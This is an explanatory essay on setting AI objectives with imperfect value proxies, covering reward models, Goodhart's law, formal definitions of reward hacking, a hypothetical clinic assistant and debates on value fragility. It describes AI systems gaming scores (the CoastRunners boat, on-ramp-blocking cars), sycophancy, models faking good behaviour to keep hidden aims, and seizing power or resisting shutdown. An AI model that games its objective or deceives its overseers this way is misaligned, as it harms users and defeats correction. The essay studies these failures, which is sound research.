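# Using imperfect concepts of value to set AI objectives, and telling when they have broken down

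## What it means to set an AI objective with a simplified concept of value

AI developers give each system an objective, usually a number to raise or a standard to meet. What people want from a system is too varied and too dependent on circumstances to write down in full, so developers use simplified concepts such as "user satisfaction", "tests passed", "wellbeing", or a list of principles. Some of these work well for their purpose. Others work until someone relies on them too heavily or applies them in a new setting, and then the system meets its objective while its users end up worse off. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human values.

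The ideal gas law in physics is a simplification whose limits people understand much better. It states that, for any gas, the pressure times the volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a fixed constant. The LibreTexts chemistry textbook page *Ideal vs. real gases and the van der Waals equation* calculates that a kilogram of oxygen in a certain container exerts a pressure of 19.1 atmospheres, and notes that the same number of molecules of any other gas would give the same figure. The law leaves out the space that real molecules take up and their attraction to each other. Under ordinary conditions the molecules are so far apart that these omissions hardly matter. The University of Texas at Austin's *Scientific Models* explains that assuming molecules occupy no space becomes unrealistic as the pressure rises.

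In measurements on air, the error grows with pressure. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the law predicts the volume of air at atmospheric pressure to within about a hundredth of a percent. At 100 atmospheres the error is still under 1%, but at 500 the air takes up almost a third more room than predicted. The error also depends on temperature. At 160 kelvin and 100 atmospheres, the prediction is off by nearly half, and a chemist who had tested the law only at room temperature would have no way of knowing this.

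A value concept is a simplified idea of what people care about, used to set an AI system's objective. The target value is what the people concerned actually care about. Like the gas law, a value concept has a range of validity, the conditions in which it is known to track its target. It can also stop having a clear meaning when the picture of the world behind it changes. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this splintering.

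Training an AI system on a value concept changes the conditions in which the concept is applied, whereas using the gas law does not compress the gas. Training moves the system's behavior towards whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well only because the concept is wrong about it. Optimization pressure is how far training pushes a system from where it started. Errors in the concept can also be harder to detect, because the target value is often slow or expensive to observe, while a chemist can measure the gas and see the error.

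### Turning a concept into a score

Someone has to decide what the target value is before anyone can ask whether a concept tracks it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, or values. These can conflict. If a person asks for something because of a mistake, or asks for help with something that will harm them, a system that follows the instruction acts against their interests.

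Developers then turn the value concept into a proxy score, a number that they can train or tell a system to raise. The oldest way to get that number is to write a formula by hand. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The formula might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula uses distance from other objects in place of a measure of breakage, so the developer has to hope that a robot that keeps its distance won't break anything.

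People can often say which of two results they prefer even when nobody can write a formula for what they want. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A few hundred of these judgments were enough to teach the robot the move. With language models, developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that people prefer it. The score combines all of people's reasons for their choices into one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,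 2026) points out that training can then raise the score through features such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, which reliably won approval when people compared answers. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI model, which is cheaper, but the score then fails to reflect anything that model overlooks.

Automatic checks don't need a judge. A program runs the system's code against unit tests, which are small checks that a piece of code returns the right output, or compares a mathematical answer with the known one. These scores are objective, but they can still be gamed because they are narrow. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer doesn't show whether the system reasoned its way there or guessed and made up the reasoning. Automatic checks also need a correct answer to check against, which many tasks lack. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on grading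 by checklist, gives medical advice as an example.

Developers can also start from written principles, but turning principles into a number takes work. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the company Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave into 329 items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They made excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback two items, so that a higher mark always means more of one behavior. Some items can't be graded from the answer alone. To detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the grader removes the user's stated opinion from the question, has the model answer again, and checks whether the substance changes. The score is a weighted sum of the marks. In their experiments, Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items and estimated the starting weights from rankings that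 AI models produced with the principles as guidance. The wording of the principles leaves the balance between, say, helpfulness and caution largely open, and a developer who wanted a different balance could change the weights by hand.

### How a score shapes behavior

A system's policy is its way of choosing actions in each situation. For a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities over possible answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the most common method of training on a score, the model produces answers, each answer receives a proxy score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Gaebler and colleagues used a simpler method, in which they picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a pool of candidates and trained the model to imitate it.

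With either method, the target value affects training only through the score. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same score, to use an example from Wang and colleagues, training does not favor the proof, and the fabrication may well be easier to produce. Early on, a rising score mostly reflects real improvement. Under stronger optimization pressure, the policy moves towards answers that were rare or absent when people built the evaluator. The system is then out of distribution, meaning that it faces situations unlike those in which developers defined the concept or trained the system, and superficial features can dominate the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

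A well-known small example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to raise its game score, which researchers assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps towards a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best. Human players who collected points also tended to get round the course, but that link did not hold for the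 way the agent played.

### Imprecise, biased, broken down

Someone who calls an objective flawed may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A concept is imprecise when it tracks the target value loosely, with errors in no particular direction. Two raters may read "helpful" differently, or the same rater may be more generous on some days than on others. Averaging over more ratings reduces these errors. A concept can be quite imprecise and still work well. Rudner and Toner observe that predicting the next word of a text is a far from perfect stand-in for giving sensible answers, but it has still proved a powerful one.

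A biased concept errs in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not help. Gaebler and colleagues cite a health system that used healthcare spending to measure medical need, which led to racial disparities in how it allocated care. When one group receives less care for the same illness, spending makes that group look healthier than it is. Amazon had the same problem with a tool that rated résumés by their similarity to those of people it had already hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", though it is unclear how much Amazon used it. In both cases, the measure was wrong before any system maximized it.

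A simplified concept of value breaks down when pursuing the proxy score further yields less target value than the baseline, which is the policy or state of affairs before anyone optimized for the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a clear example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars move roughly as they would with human drivers. When the self-driving cars were trained to raise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and the average rose, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

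A concept can be biased without having broken down. Suppose a résumé tool is unfair to women but still picks stronger candidates on average than the recruiters did. Pursuing its score has beaten the baseline if the target value is the average strength of the people hired, but it may not have if the target value includes fair treatment of applicants. We therefore can't reliably judge whether a concept has broken down unless we have stated the target value accurately.

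### A formal definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the target value. People tend to know it when they see it, as Laidlaw remarked in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), but it is hard to define exactly. If the score were the target value with a minus sign in front, raising it would do harm, but nobody would say that a good measure had gone wrong, because it never measured the right thing. If training produces results that are mediocre but not terrible, it is unclear whether to call that hacking. In an earlier attempt to define reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues found that a score is completely safe from it only if the score equals the true reward up to scaling, which hardly any real score does.

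Laidlaw and colleagues deal with both difficulties by referring everything to a baseline. Their notation is as follows.

- s is a state, the situation the system is in, and a is the action it takes there.
- R(s, a) is the true reward, the amount of target value that comes from taking action a in state s. R̃(s, a) is the proxy score for the same thing.
- π is a policy, and π_base is the baseline policy.
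- μ_π(s, a) is the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. Earlier moments count for more than later ones, at a rate set by a discount factor.
- J(π, R) is the average of R over that distribution, in other words how much target value the policy earns. J(π, R̃) is its average proxy score.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are standard deviations: how widely the true reward and the proxy score vary around their averages under the baseline.

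A proxy score is r-correlated with the true reward if

r = E[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R(s, a) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] > 0

where E means the average over the states and actions that occur under the baseline. Each bracket measures how far one quantity lies above or below its usual level. If the two tend to be high together and low together, r is positive, and its largest possible value is 1. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimized for such a proxy score, satisfies

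J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

so that it earns less target value than the baseline. If a policy that is optimal for the score does this, the score is "hackable".

The entry requirement is weak, since a correlation of 0.05 satisfies it as well as one of 0.95, and r gives almost no information about situations that the baseline rarely reaches. The threshold is also lenient. If the target value rises from 10 at the baseline to 14 and then falls to 12 as training continues, the definition doesn't count this as hacking, even though the last stretch of training did damage. Later work still uses the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition covers only scores that are reasonable to optimize. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same setting, including the training method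 that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, which keeps a policy close to its baseline.

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the definition to five simulated tasks to check that it picks out the cases people have in mind. In each task, the proxy score correlated with the true reward under the baseline, but optimizing the score without restraint pushed the true reward below the baseline. Higher figures are better, and units differ between rows.

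| Task | Proxy score | True reward | Baseline | After optimizing the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed | Shorter total commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | Includes political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts weight on saving insulin costs | Patient health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model answers | Small reward model | Larger reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
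| Watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing where all plants look watered | Plants watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The researchers could fill in the last two columns because they had chosen the true reward themselves. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe R directly. The language-model row still calls for some caution, because the "true" reward there is another reward model, and the researchers found that it could also be hacked under enough optimization pressure.

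### The clinic assistant

Suppose a clinic offers an AI assistant to patients with a chronic illness. Between appointments, patients write to the assistant about symptoms, medicines, diet and whether to see a doctor. After each conversation, they rate their satisfaction from one to five. The developer trains a reward model to predict these ratings, then trains the assistant to raise the predicted rating.

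The target value is the patients' long-term health and their ability to understand their illness and make their own decisions about it. In Gabriel's terms, this is closer to the patients' interests than to their instructions. The value concept is patient satisfaction, and the proxy score is the predicted rating. The baseline is the same language model before training on ratings, answering from the clinic's written guidance.

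In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, s is the patient's situation and the conversation so far, and a is the assistant's next reply. r is plausibly positive, because under the baseline patients probably give high ratings to clear, correct and attentive answers, and those answers also tend to be good for them. The ratings will be imprecise, since a patient in pain may give a two to excellent advice. Patients may also bias the ratings by consistently marking the assistant down for unwelcome news, such as that they need to come in for a test. The concept will have broken down if patients do worse with the trained assistant than they would have done with the untrained one, however satisfied they are. The clinic gets the ratings the same day, but the effects on health may take months or years to appear.

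## Deciding whether an imperfect concept is acceptable at all

Every concept of value leaves something out, so developers will never have a complete one to use. But some AI safety researchers hold that an omission can be fatal once a system is powerful enough. If they are right, nobody should give a powerful system a simplified concept, however carefully chosen. Their argument is easiest to follow through a thought experiment about wishes.

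### The wish-granting machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The device has no mind, and it makes some outcomes more probable and others less.

*Value is Complex and Fragile* retells a story in which a person in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside, and asks a wish-granting machine to get her out. The gas main explodes and the blast throws her body clear. The machine has a button that rolls back time, so the person tries again and rules out explosions. This time the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. A dozen attempts later, the wish specifies that within ten minutes she must be sitting in a nearby chair, with no physical or mental damage. Thirteen firemen rush in, and one brings her out safely, but the rest die or suffer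 crippling injuries.

People recognize a bad outcome when they see it or happen to imagine it, but they have no complete list of what they would object to, so the person never thought "and don't sacrifice the firemen". Each new condition rules out one bad way of granting the wish and leaves the machine to find another, hence the retelling's conclusion that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human value system".

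Yudkowsky later added a note to the original essay to correct a common misreading. The story is about how much a system's goals would have to include, and does not imply that an AI system would be unable to understand human values. A present-day language model could easily explain what is wrong with trading twelve firemen for one mother. But if developers train it on a score that ignores firemen, the training will not reward it for acting on that knowledge.

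The rollback button usually gets too little attention. It lets the person undo early mistakes with almost no harm and use each one to improve the wish. Without the button, the first wish kills the mother, even though the wish is equally incomplete in both cases.

### Why a small omission might be fatal

The complexity of value alone would not rule out simplified concepts. A photograph takes millions of numbers to record, but changing a few of them makes no visible difference, whereas one wrong digit in a short telephone number connects the caller to a stranger. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion requires at least some parts of value to be like the digits of a telephone number, where a single error ruins the result.

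In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals shapes the future, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He gives examples of minds that would produce such a future. One has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would make the future nearly worthless, but he does not think this is true of every value.

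These illustrations don't explain why the same should happen with other omissions. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the closest thing to a general argument, known as extremal Goodhart. Here U is the true measure of value and V is the slightly wrong one.

1. Among familiar options, U and V go together, so an option that scores well on V is usually good.
2. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger set of options for the one with the highest V.
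3. Across that larger set, U and V no longer go together. Learning that an option has the highest possible V therefore tells us nothing about its U.
4. The U we should expect from the chosen option is then just the average U of an option picked at random from the whole set.
5. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless to people, so that average is close to zero.

The third step assumes a complete loss of correlation, and Carlsmith points out that nobody has properly explained when or why this would happen. The argument also assumes that the objective stays fixed, that the system optimizes it to an extreme, that nobody can correct the system along the way, and that the things people value occupy a tiny part of all possible outcomes.

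Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows what each contributes. If good outcomes were common, extreme optimization of the wrong measure would produce a mediocre outcome that people might accept. If people could change the objective or stop the system, they would lose whatever it destroyed before they acted, but they would keep the rest of the future. If the system searched only among familiar options, it would never reach the region where U and V diverge, and the rarity of good outcomes would be irrelevant because the system would not be drawing at random. The argument therefore depends on extreme optimization and on the claim that the correlation vanishes at the extreme. The rarity of good outcomes determines how bad the result is, and the lack of correction makes it permanent.

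### Katja Grace's doubts

Carlsmith notes an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that the examples of leaving out boredom, contact with reality or consciousness all involve a rather particular kind of slight error, in which someone writing out a description forgets an entire item. Grace doubts that a system that learned its values from data would make this mistake. A person listing the features of a face might forget nostrils, but a model trained on photographs is unlikely to. Its concept of a face will be wrong in other ways, most of which still produce something that looks very much like a face.

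Grace also questions whether an AI system would take over suddenly. If AI systems gradually become a large part of how the world runs, while people keep modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on how hard the imperfect objectives push things off course and how fast people can push back. We already live among companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in line. Grace treats the sizes of these effects as open empirical questions and doesn't claim that the answers are bound to be reassuring.

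An obvious reply to the example of faces was that a face generator is designed to produce typical faces, whereas the fragility argument is about the image the model rates as most face-like. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. But asking a current image generator for the most cat-like picture it can make produces a reasonable cat. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, leans towards adjusting the image as the better test, but points out that we don't know what this would produce if we could do it with a human brain.

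The word "slightly" raises a further difficulty, because two descriptions of a good outcome may look almost identical to a person and still be far apart in the terms a system uses internally. A developer who finds that a learned concept agrees with people on a thousand test cases has shown only that the two are close on similar cases, not that they are close in whatever sense matters to the system's search.

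Grace's picture also requires training to keep moving the system towards the intended concept. If a system has learned to behave well only so that people won't change its real aims, there is no reason to expect those aims to be close to the intended concept. Companies and governments stay in line partly because none of them is stronger than all the others combined, so it's unclear how much their example should reassure us about a system that might be.

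Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the near miss too. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains why *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with Nate Soares, puts little emphasis on the fragility thesis. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to produce a system that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music and freedom, and expects objectives that are roughly right on the training data but have their maximum somewhere quite different. This makes the dispute more tractable, because it becomes partly a question about how learned concepts carry over to new cases, which people can test with experiments.

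### Do other people fail the same test?

The extremal Goodhart argument sets no minimum on how much U and V must differ, so Carlsmith asks what it implies about humans, who don't have exactly the same values either. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of ideal experiences inside a machine. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, their values would lead to a future without value. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, agree about most practical matters with negative utilitarians, who care mainly about suffering. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would settle for an empty one. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that people shouldn't trust even their own future selves, whose values may have been changed by a persuasive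 book.

One response is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other. Carlsmith accepts this distinction, but it makes fragility a matter of degree, and the argument gives no way to calculate how much difference is too much. Carlsmith guesses that plenty of humans, given such power, would create a universe far better than a worthless one. If that is right, slightly wrong optimization need not be as bad as a random draw.

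A cautious reader might not put much weight on the guess alone, since no human has ever optimized the world without opposition. But the objection doesn't depend on the guess. Anyone who uses the fragility argument against a particular value concept needs to explain why it applies to that concept but not to another person's conscience.

Some objectives also seem to avoid the problem. In the later essay, Carlsmith mentions values mostly about preventing some specific thing, such as suffering, and values that include some concern for how things go by other people's standards. Carlsmith adds that the second kind may be hard to get right, since there are many ways to care about other people's values and some would go badly under heavy optimization.

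### Ruling actions out

In that later essay, Carlsmith largely concedes that long-term goals are fragile. He accepts that if a system optimizes the far future extremely hard for values that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He proposes that developers avoid building such a system and aim instead for one that follows instructions and won't seize power or resist being shut down. He thinks this goal tolerates more error.

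Two AI systems could both behave honestly throughout training while one cares about honesty as people understand it and the other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system is safe as long as schmonesty and honesty agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Two people with somewhat different ideas of honesty can trust each other on much the same basis. The mismatch should make us less sure about new cases, but it doesn't mean we should expect betrayal.

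An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith compares this with recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which takes a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. A concept used to rule out actions can have quite large errors that nobody goes looking for.

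A system with a demanding goal may search for the gaps in an imperfect concept. If it has a rule against lying, for example, it has a reason to find misleading statements that fall just outside its concept of a lie. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, and Carlsmith treats it as serious. Giving the rule more weight doesn't straightforwardly help. With too little weight, the system breaks the rule when the stakes are high, and with too much, it can become so cautious that it stops being useful. One reader of the essay objected that current training rewards results, so it would probably produce a system that mainly pursues results and follows rules only superficially.

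Carlsmith argues that the danger of an imperfect concept depends on what the system can do. If it has a thousand ways to take over, a rule against lying may block only half of them. If people have already closed off most of those routes, the rule has far fewer left to block. Carlsmith also observes that nobody has yet argued in any detail that a slightly wrong rule typically leads to catastrophe rather than odd behavior. Even so, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems whose motives nobody understands.

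A rule meant to exclude some answers can become a score again when a developer trains a system to follow it. Suppose a second model judges whether each answer is honest, and training rewards the answers that pass. Training then favors whatever the second model passes, including dishonest answers that it misjudges.

### Armstrong's case for partial rules

The replies so far are mostly defensive, but Stuart Armstrong makes a positive case for working with imperfect concepts. He starts from the observation that nobody has a perfect one. Some philosophers think moral truths exist and we might discover them, while others think people construct morality. Neither group has a complete theory that anyone could program into a machine, or a procedure sure to produce one, so it makes little sense to judge a value concept by how far it is from the ideal.

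People manage without a perfect set of moral rules. They start with a partial list of rules of thumb and extend it when they meet cases it doesn't cover. They often agree that one extension is better than another even when they can't describe the best possible rule. Armstrong thinks that AI safety research should study this step from one imperfect picture of the world to the next, and that researchers have spent too much effort on approximating a perfect picture.

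A concept then only has to work for the cases it will be applied to. Armstrong borrows an example from Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. If workers remove odd objects before they reach the sorting robot, the robot doesn't need a theory of what makes something truly an egg, only a way to handle any odd objects the workers miss. Likewise, we don't have to settle the ethics of creating a race of willing slaves if we never create one.

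Armstrong separates two situations in which a concept stops being a reliable guide. Sometimes people can see at once that the system has misread them. For example, a robot that is supposed to put one toy brick on top of another might turn the brick upside down instead, and a little more feedback would fix the problem. At other times people don't know what they want either, because the new case has only some of the features that had always occurred together. Asking them again won't help until they have worked out what they want, and the system has good reason to be cautious in the meantime.

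The weak point is the phrase "the cases that it will meet", because an optimizer partly determines which situations arise, whereas a sorting robot has no control over what comes down the conveyor belt. Armstrong's own example is an AI chief executive told to make money. Under present laws and the usual limits on an executive's power, it might behave much like a human one. If it were capable enough to escape those limits, it could devote everything it can reach to a process that makes money and produces nothing of value. The same thing happened on a small scale in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, where training on average speed created the blocked on-ramps that made average speed a bad measure.

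According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors' desires led them to have children, and only the invention of contraception revealed that those desires had never been for children as such. Carlsmith thinks such a jump to unfamiliar situations is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase a system's abilities only in settings where it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level of ability, and keep training it on the tasks it actually performs.

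Armstrong's case seems to me strongest for a system that responds to situations as they arise and can ask someone for guidance. It weakens as the system becomes able to create new situations faster than anyone can extend the concept to cover them.

### Could any formula be perfect?

The fragility argument requires values to be exactly right, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any formula could meet that standard. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field have proved that certain sets of reasonable-sounding principles contradict each other.

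The simplest of these results in Eckersley's paper comes from Gustaf Arrhenius. The example below uses invented numbers, and a welfare level above zero means a life worth living.

1. Start with 1,000 people at welfare 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at welfare 1. Everyone already there is better off and the newcomers' lives are worth living, so this isn't worse.
2. Replace that very unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone has welfare 2. If equality matters at all, this should be at least as good, provided that the group of newcomers was large enough.
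3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original 1,000 people. Their lives were excellent, and the million have lives barely worth living. Surely the original population was at least as good.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the first, and the fourth denies it. Any formula that ranks all four populations must contradict one of the steps. A formula that maximizes total wellbeing contradicts the fourth, because it ranks an enormous population of barely tolerable lives above the first population. Maximizing average wellbeing has a different problem, because adding a few horribly tortured people to a happy population can count as better than adding a great many people who are almost as happy as the rest.

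Letting a system learn the formula from human judgments doesn't help. If it still learns a complete ranking of outcomes, that ranking violates one of the principles, and the people supplying the judgments feel the same conflict. Mixing the objectives doesn't help either. A weighting of total against average wellbeing that seems sensible for today's population could let the total dominate the average once the population grew.

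Eckersley's preferred response is to build the uncertainty into the objective. A system might treat some outcomes as impossible to rank. In that case at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the system can assign a probability to each comparison. Suppose that a cycle has n + 1 steps, and let pᵢ be the probability that the correct ranking violates step i. Every consistent ranking violates at least one step, so

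p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

and the largest of these probabilities is at least 1/(n + 1). For the four steps above, at least one principle has a 25% chance or more of being wrong, however the system spreads its doubts.

Faced with options it can't rank, a system could ask a person, do nothing, look for a clearly better option or choose at random. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful system with an uncertain objective would leave other agents alone unless they threatened a wide range of goals, whereas one certain of an open-ended goal would nearly always try to disempower them. There is a good objection to this conjecture. Carlsmith points out that a system unsure what people want has a reason to find out by means they would hate, such as scanning their brains, and may stop deferring to them once it has its answer.

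These theorems apply only to choices that affect who will exist and how well they will live, and most AI systems rarely make such choices openly. Eckersley argues that some make them without anyone noticing, for example when software helps a health service divide doctors' time between treatments that lengthen life, improve it or restore fertility. But the theorems do undercut the demand for a perfect value concept, because if every complete ranking conflicts with something people firmly believe, a developer can't reject a concept merely because it does too.

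### What preferences leave out

Defining what is good by people's preferences does not avoid these problems, because a choice reveals little about what someone values. Most reward models in effect use this definition, since they learn from choices between pairs of answers. Two patients may both prefer a plain answer, one because it is easier to understand and the other because it hides a frightening statistic. Their choices look the same in the data, although the first patient is better off with the plain answer and the second may not be. This is an example of Gabriel's distinction between preferences and interests.

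A preference score also handles hard choices badly. Eckersley notes that when somebody can't say which of two outcomes is better, existing systems assume either that the person doesn't know or that the two are about equally good. But the person may be torn between things that they can't trade off. Free parking would be enough to make a patient choose between two equally good clinics, but not between a treatment that would prolong life and one that would preserve independence, if the patient is torn between them. A single number for each treatment can't represent this, because if the two numbers were equal, a small addition to one would break the tie.

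Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people may implicitly commit a system to ignoring those who will live later. Anyone who uses such a method necessarily takes a position on whose preferences count, because future people have made no choices to record.

A utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, can be a practical abstraction for a particular decision without being a true description of anybody's values. Eckersley mentions that Britain's National Health Service uses a measure called the quality-adjusted life year, which counts each year of life gained but gives less weight to years in poor health. An official can use it to compare two drugs without believing that it captures everything that matters about a life. Problems arise when people forget what the measure leaves out and use it to decide a question that depends mainly on those omissions.

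### The clinic's decision

The developer in the invented clinic has to decide whether patient satisfaction is good enough to use as an objective. The arguments above narrow that decision to a few facts about the system and its setting, though they don't settle the question for all simplified concepts.

The first thing to establish is how much optimization pressure the assistant will be under. Extremal Goodhart concerns the highest score over an immense range of options, whereas the clinic's assistant only writes replies to patients. Modest training on ratings will mostly make those replies clearer and kinder. Much more training could produce the replies that patients like best, which may well be the ones that tell them there is nothing to worry about.

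Reversibility matters as much, and the clinic's two uses of the assistant differ in this respect. A patient who gets a clumsy explanation of a diet plan can ask again, but if the assistant persuades someone to ignore chest pain, restoring last week's version of the software won't undo the harm.

Someone must also be able to correct the assistant and to find out in time that it needs correcting. The clinic's doctors can do this when they discuss the assistant's advice with patients at the next appointment, but not when a patient felt reassured by the advice and never made an appointment. A high rating from that patient makes the problem even harder to notice, because it looks like evidence that nothing is wrong.

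Finally, the developer should ask how far the assistant will go beyond familiar cases. Satisfaction probably reflects good care reasonably well when patients who know their illness ask routine questions. Nobody has checked whether it does for patients with a new diagnosis or unusual symptoms. The assistant may also create unfamiliar cases, for instance if patients trust it so much that they stop calling the clinic.

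Without the training, though, patients would get the baseline model's stiffer answers, which some would misunderstand or not bother to read. On balance, the developer can reasonably use satisfaction to improve how the assistant explains things a doctor has already decided. It is not an acceptable objective for advice about whether to see a doctor.

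## Estimating how much optimization the concept can bear

The clinic's developer has accepted patient satisfaction as an objective for explanations but still has to decide when to stop training. The right stopping point depends largely on the score's errors far from the baseline, where the developer has the least data.

### How a score and its target come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its target once people optimize the measure.

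- The regressional route needs only random error. The student with the top mark in an exam is probably good but was probably also lucky, and will tend to do a little worse next time.
- The extremal route opens when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Office workers who exercise more tend to be healthier, but this tells us little about exercising for ten hours a day.
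- The causal route opens when the measure and the target go together although the measure doesn't produce the target. Children from homes full of books tend to read well, but a crate of unopened books teaches nobody to read.
- The adversarial route needs someone with other aims who knows about the measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

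Random error sounds like the mildest of these problems, but it can cancel the whole benefit of optimization if large errors are common enough.

### Is any score safe at every pressure?

Ideally, a concept could bear any amount of optimization. Skalse and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

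J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values that a policy earns under the two reward functions. If Π contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, and no switch between policies in the set can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here as long as together they are worth no more than any single room the owner kept.

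This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can clean each room with some probability, and the owner again rewards it for the attic and the bedroom. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, its proxy score and true reward are both 0.5. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, its proxy score falls to 0.4 but its true reward rises to 1.4. The proxy is therefore hackable, although it was safe for the simpler robot.

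The theorem generalizes this. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, if a set of policies Π contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in Π the same value, and two are equivalent if they rank the policies in Π the same way. An open set here contains only policies that give every action some chance in every state, and it includes every such policy that is close enough to one of its members. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) contains an open set, so the theorem covers it.

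The reason is that a policy's value is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. An open set of policies allows small changes in every direction, including that one.

Skalse and colleagues showed that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper adds that the policies' weights must not all lie on a single line, a condition missing from the original statement. A developer who chooses between ten finished versions of an assistant is choosing from a finite set. But the result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and patient satisfaction may not be one.

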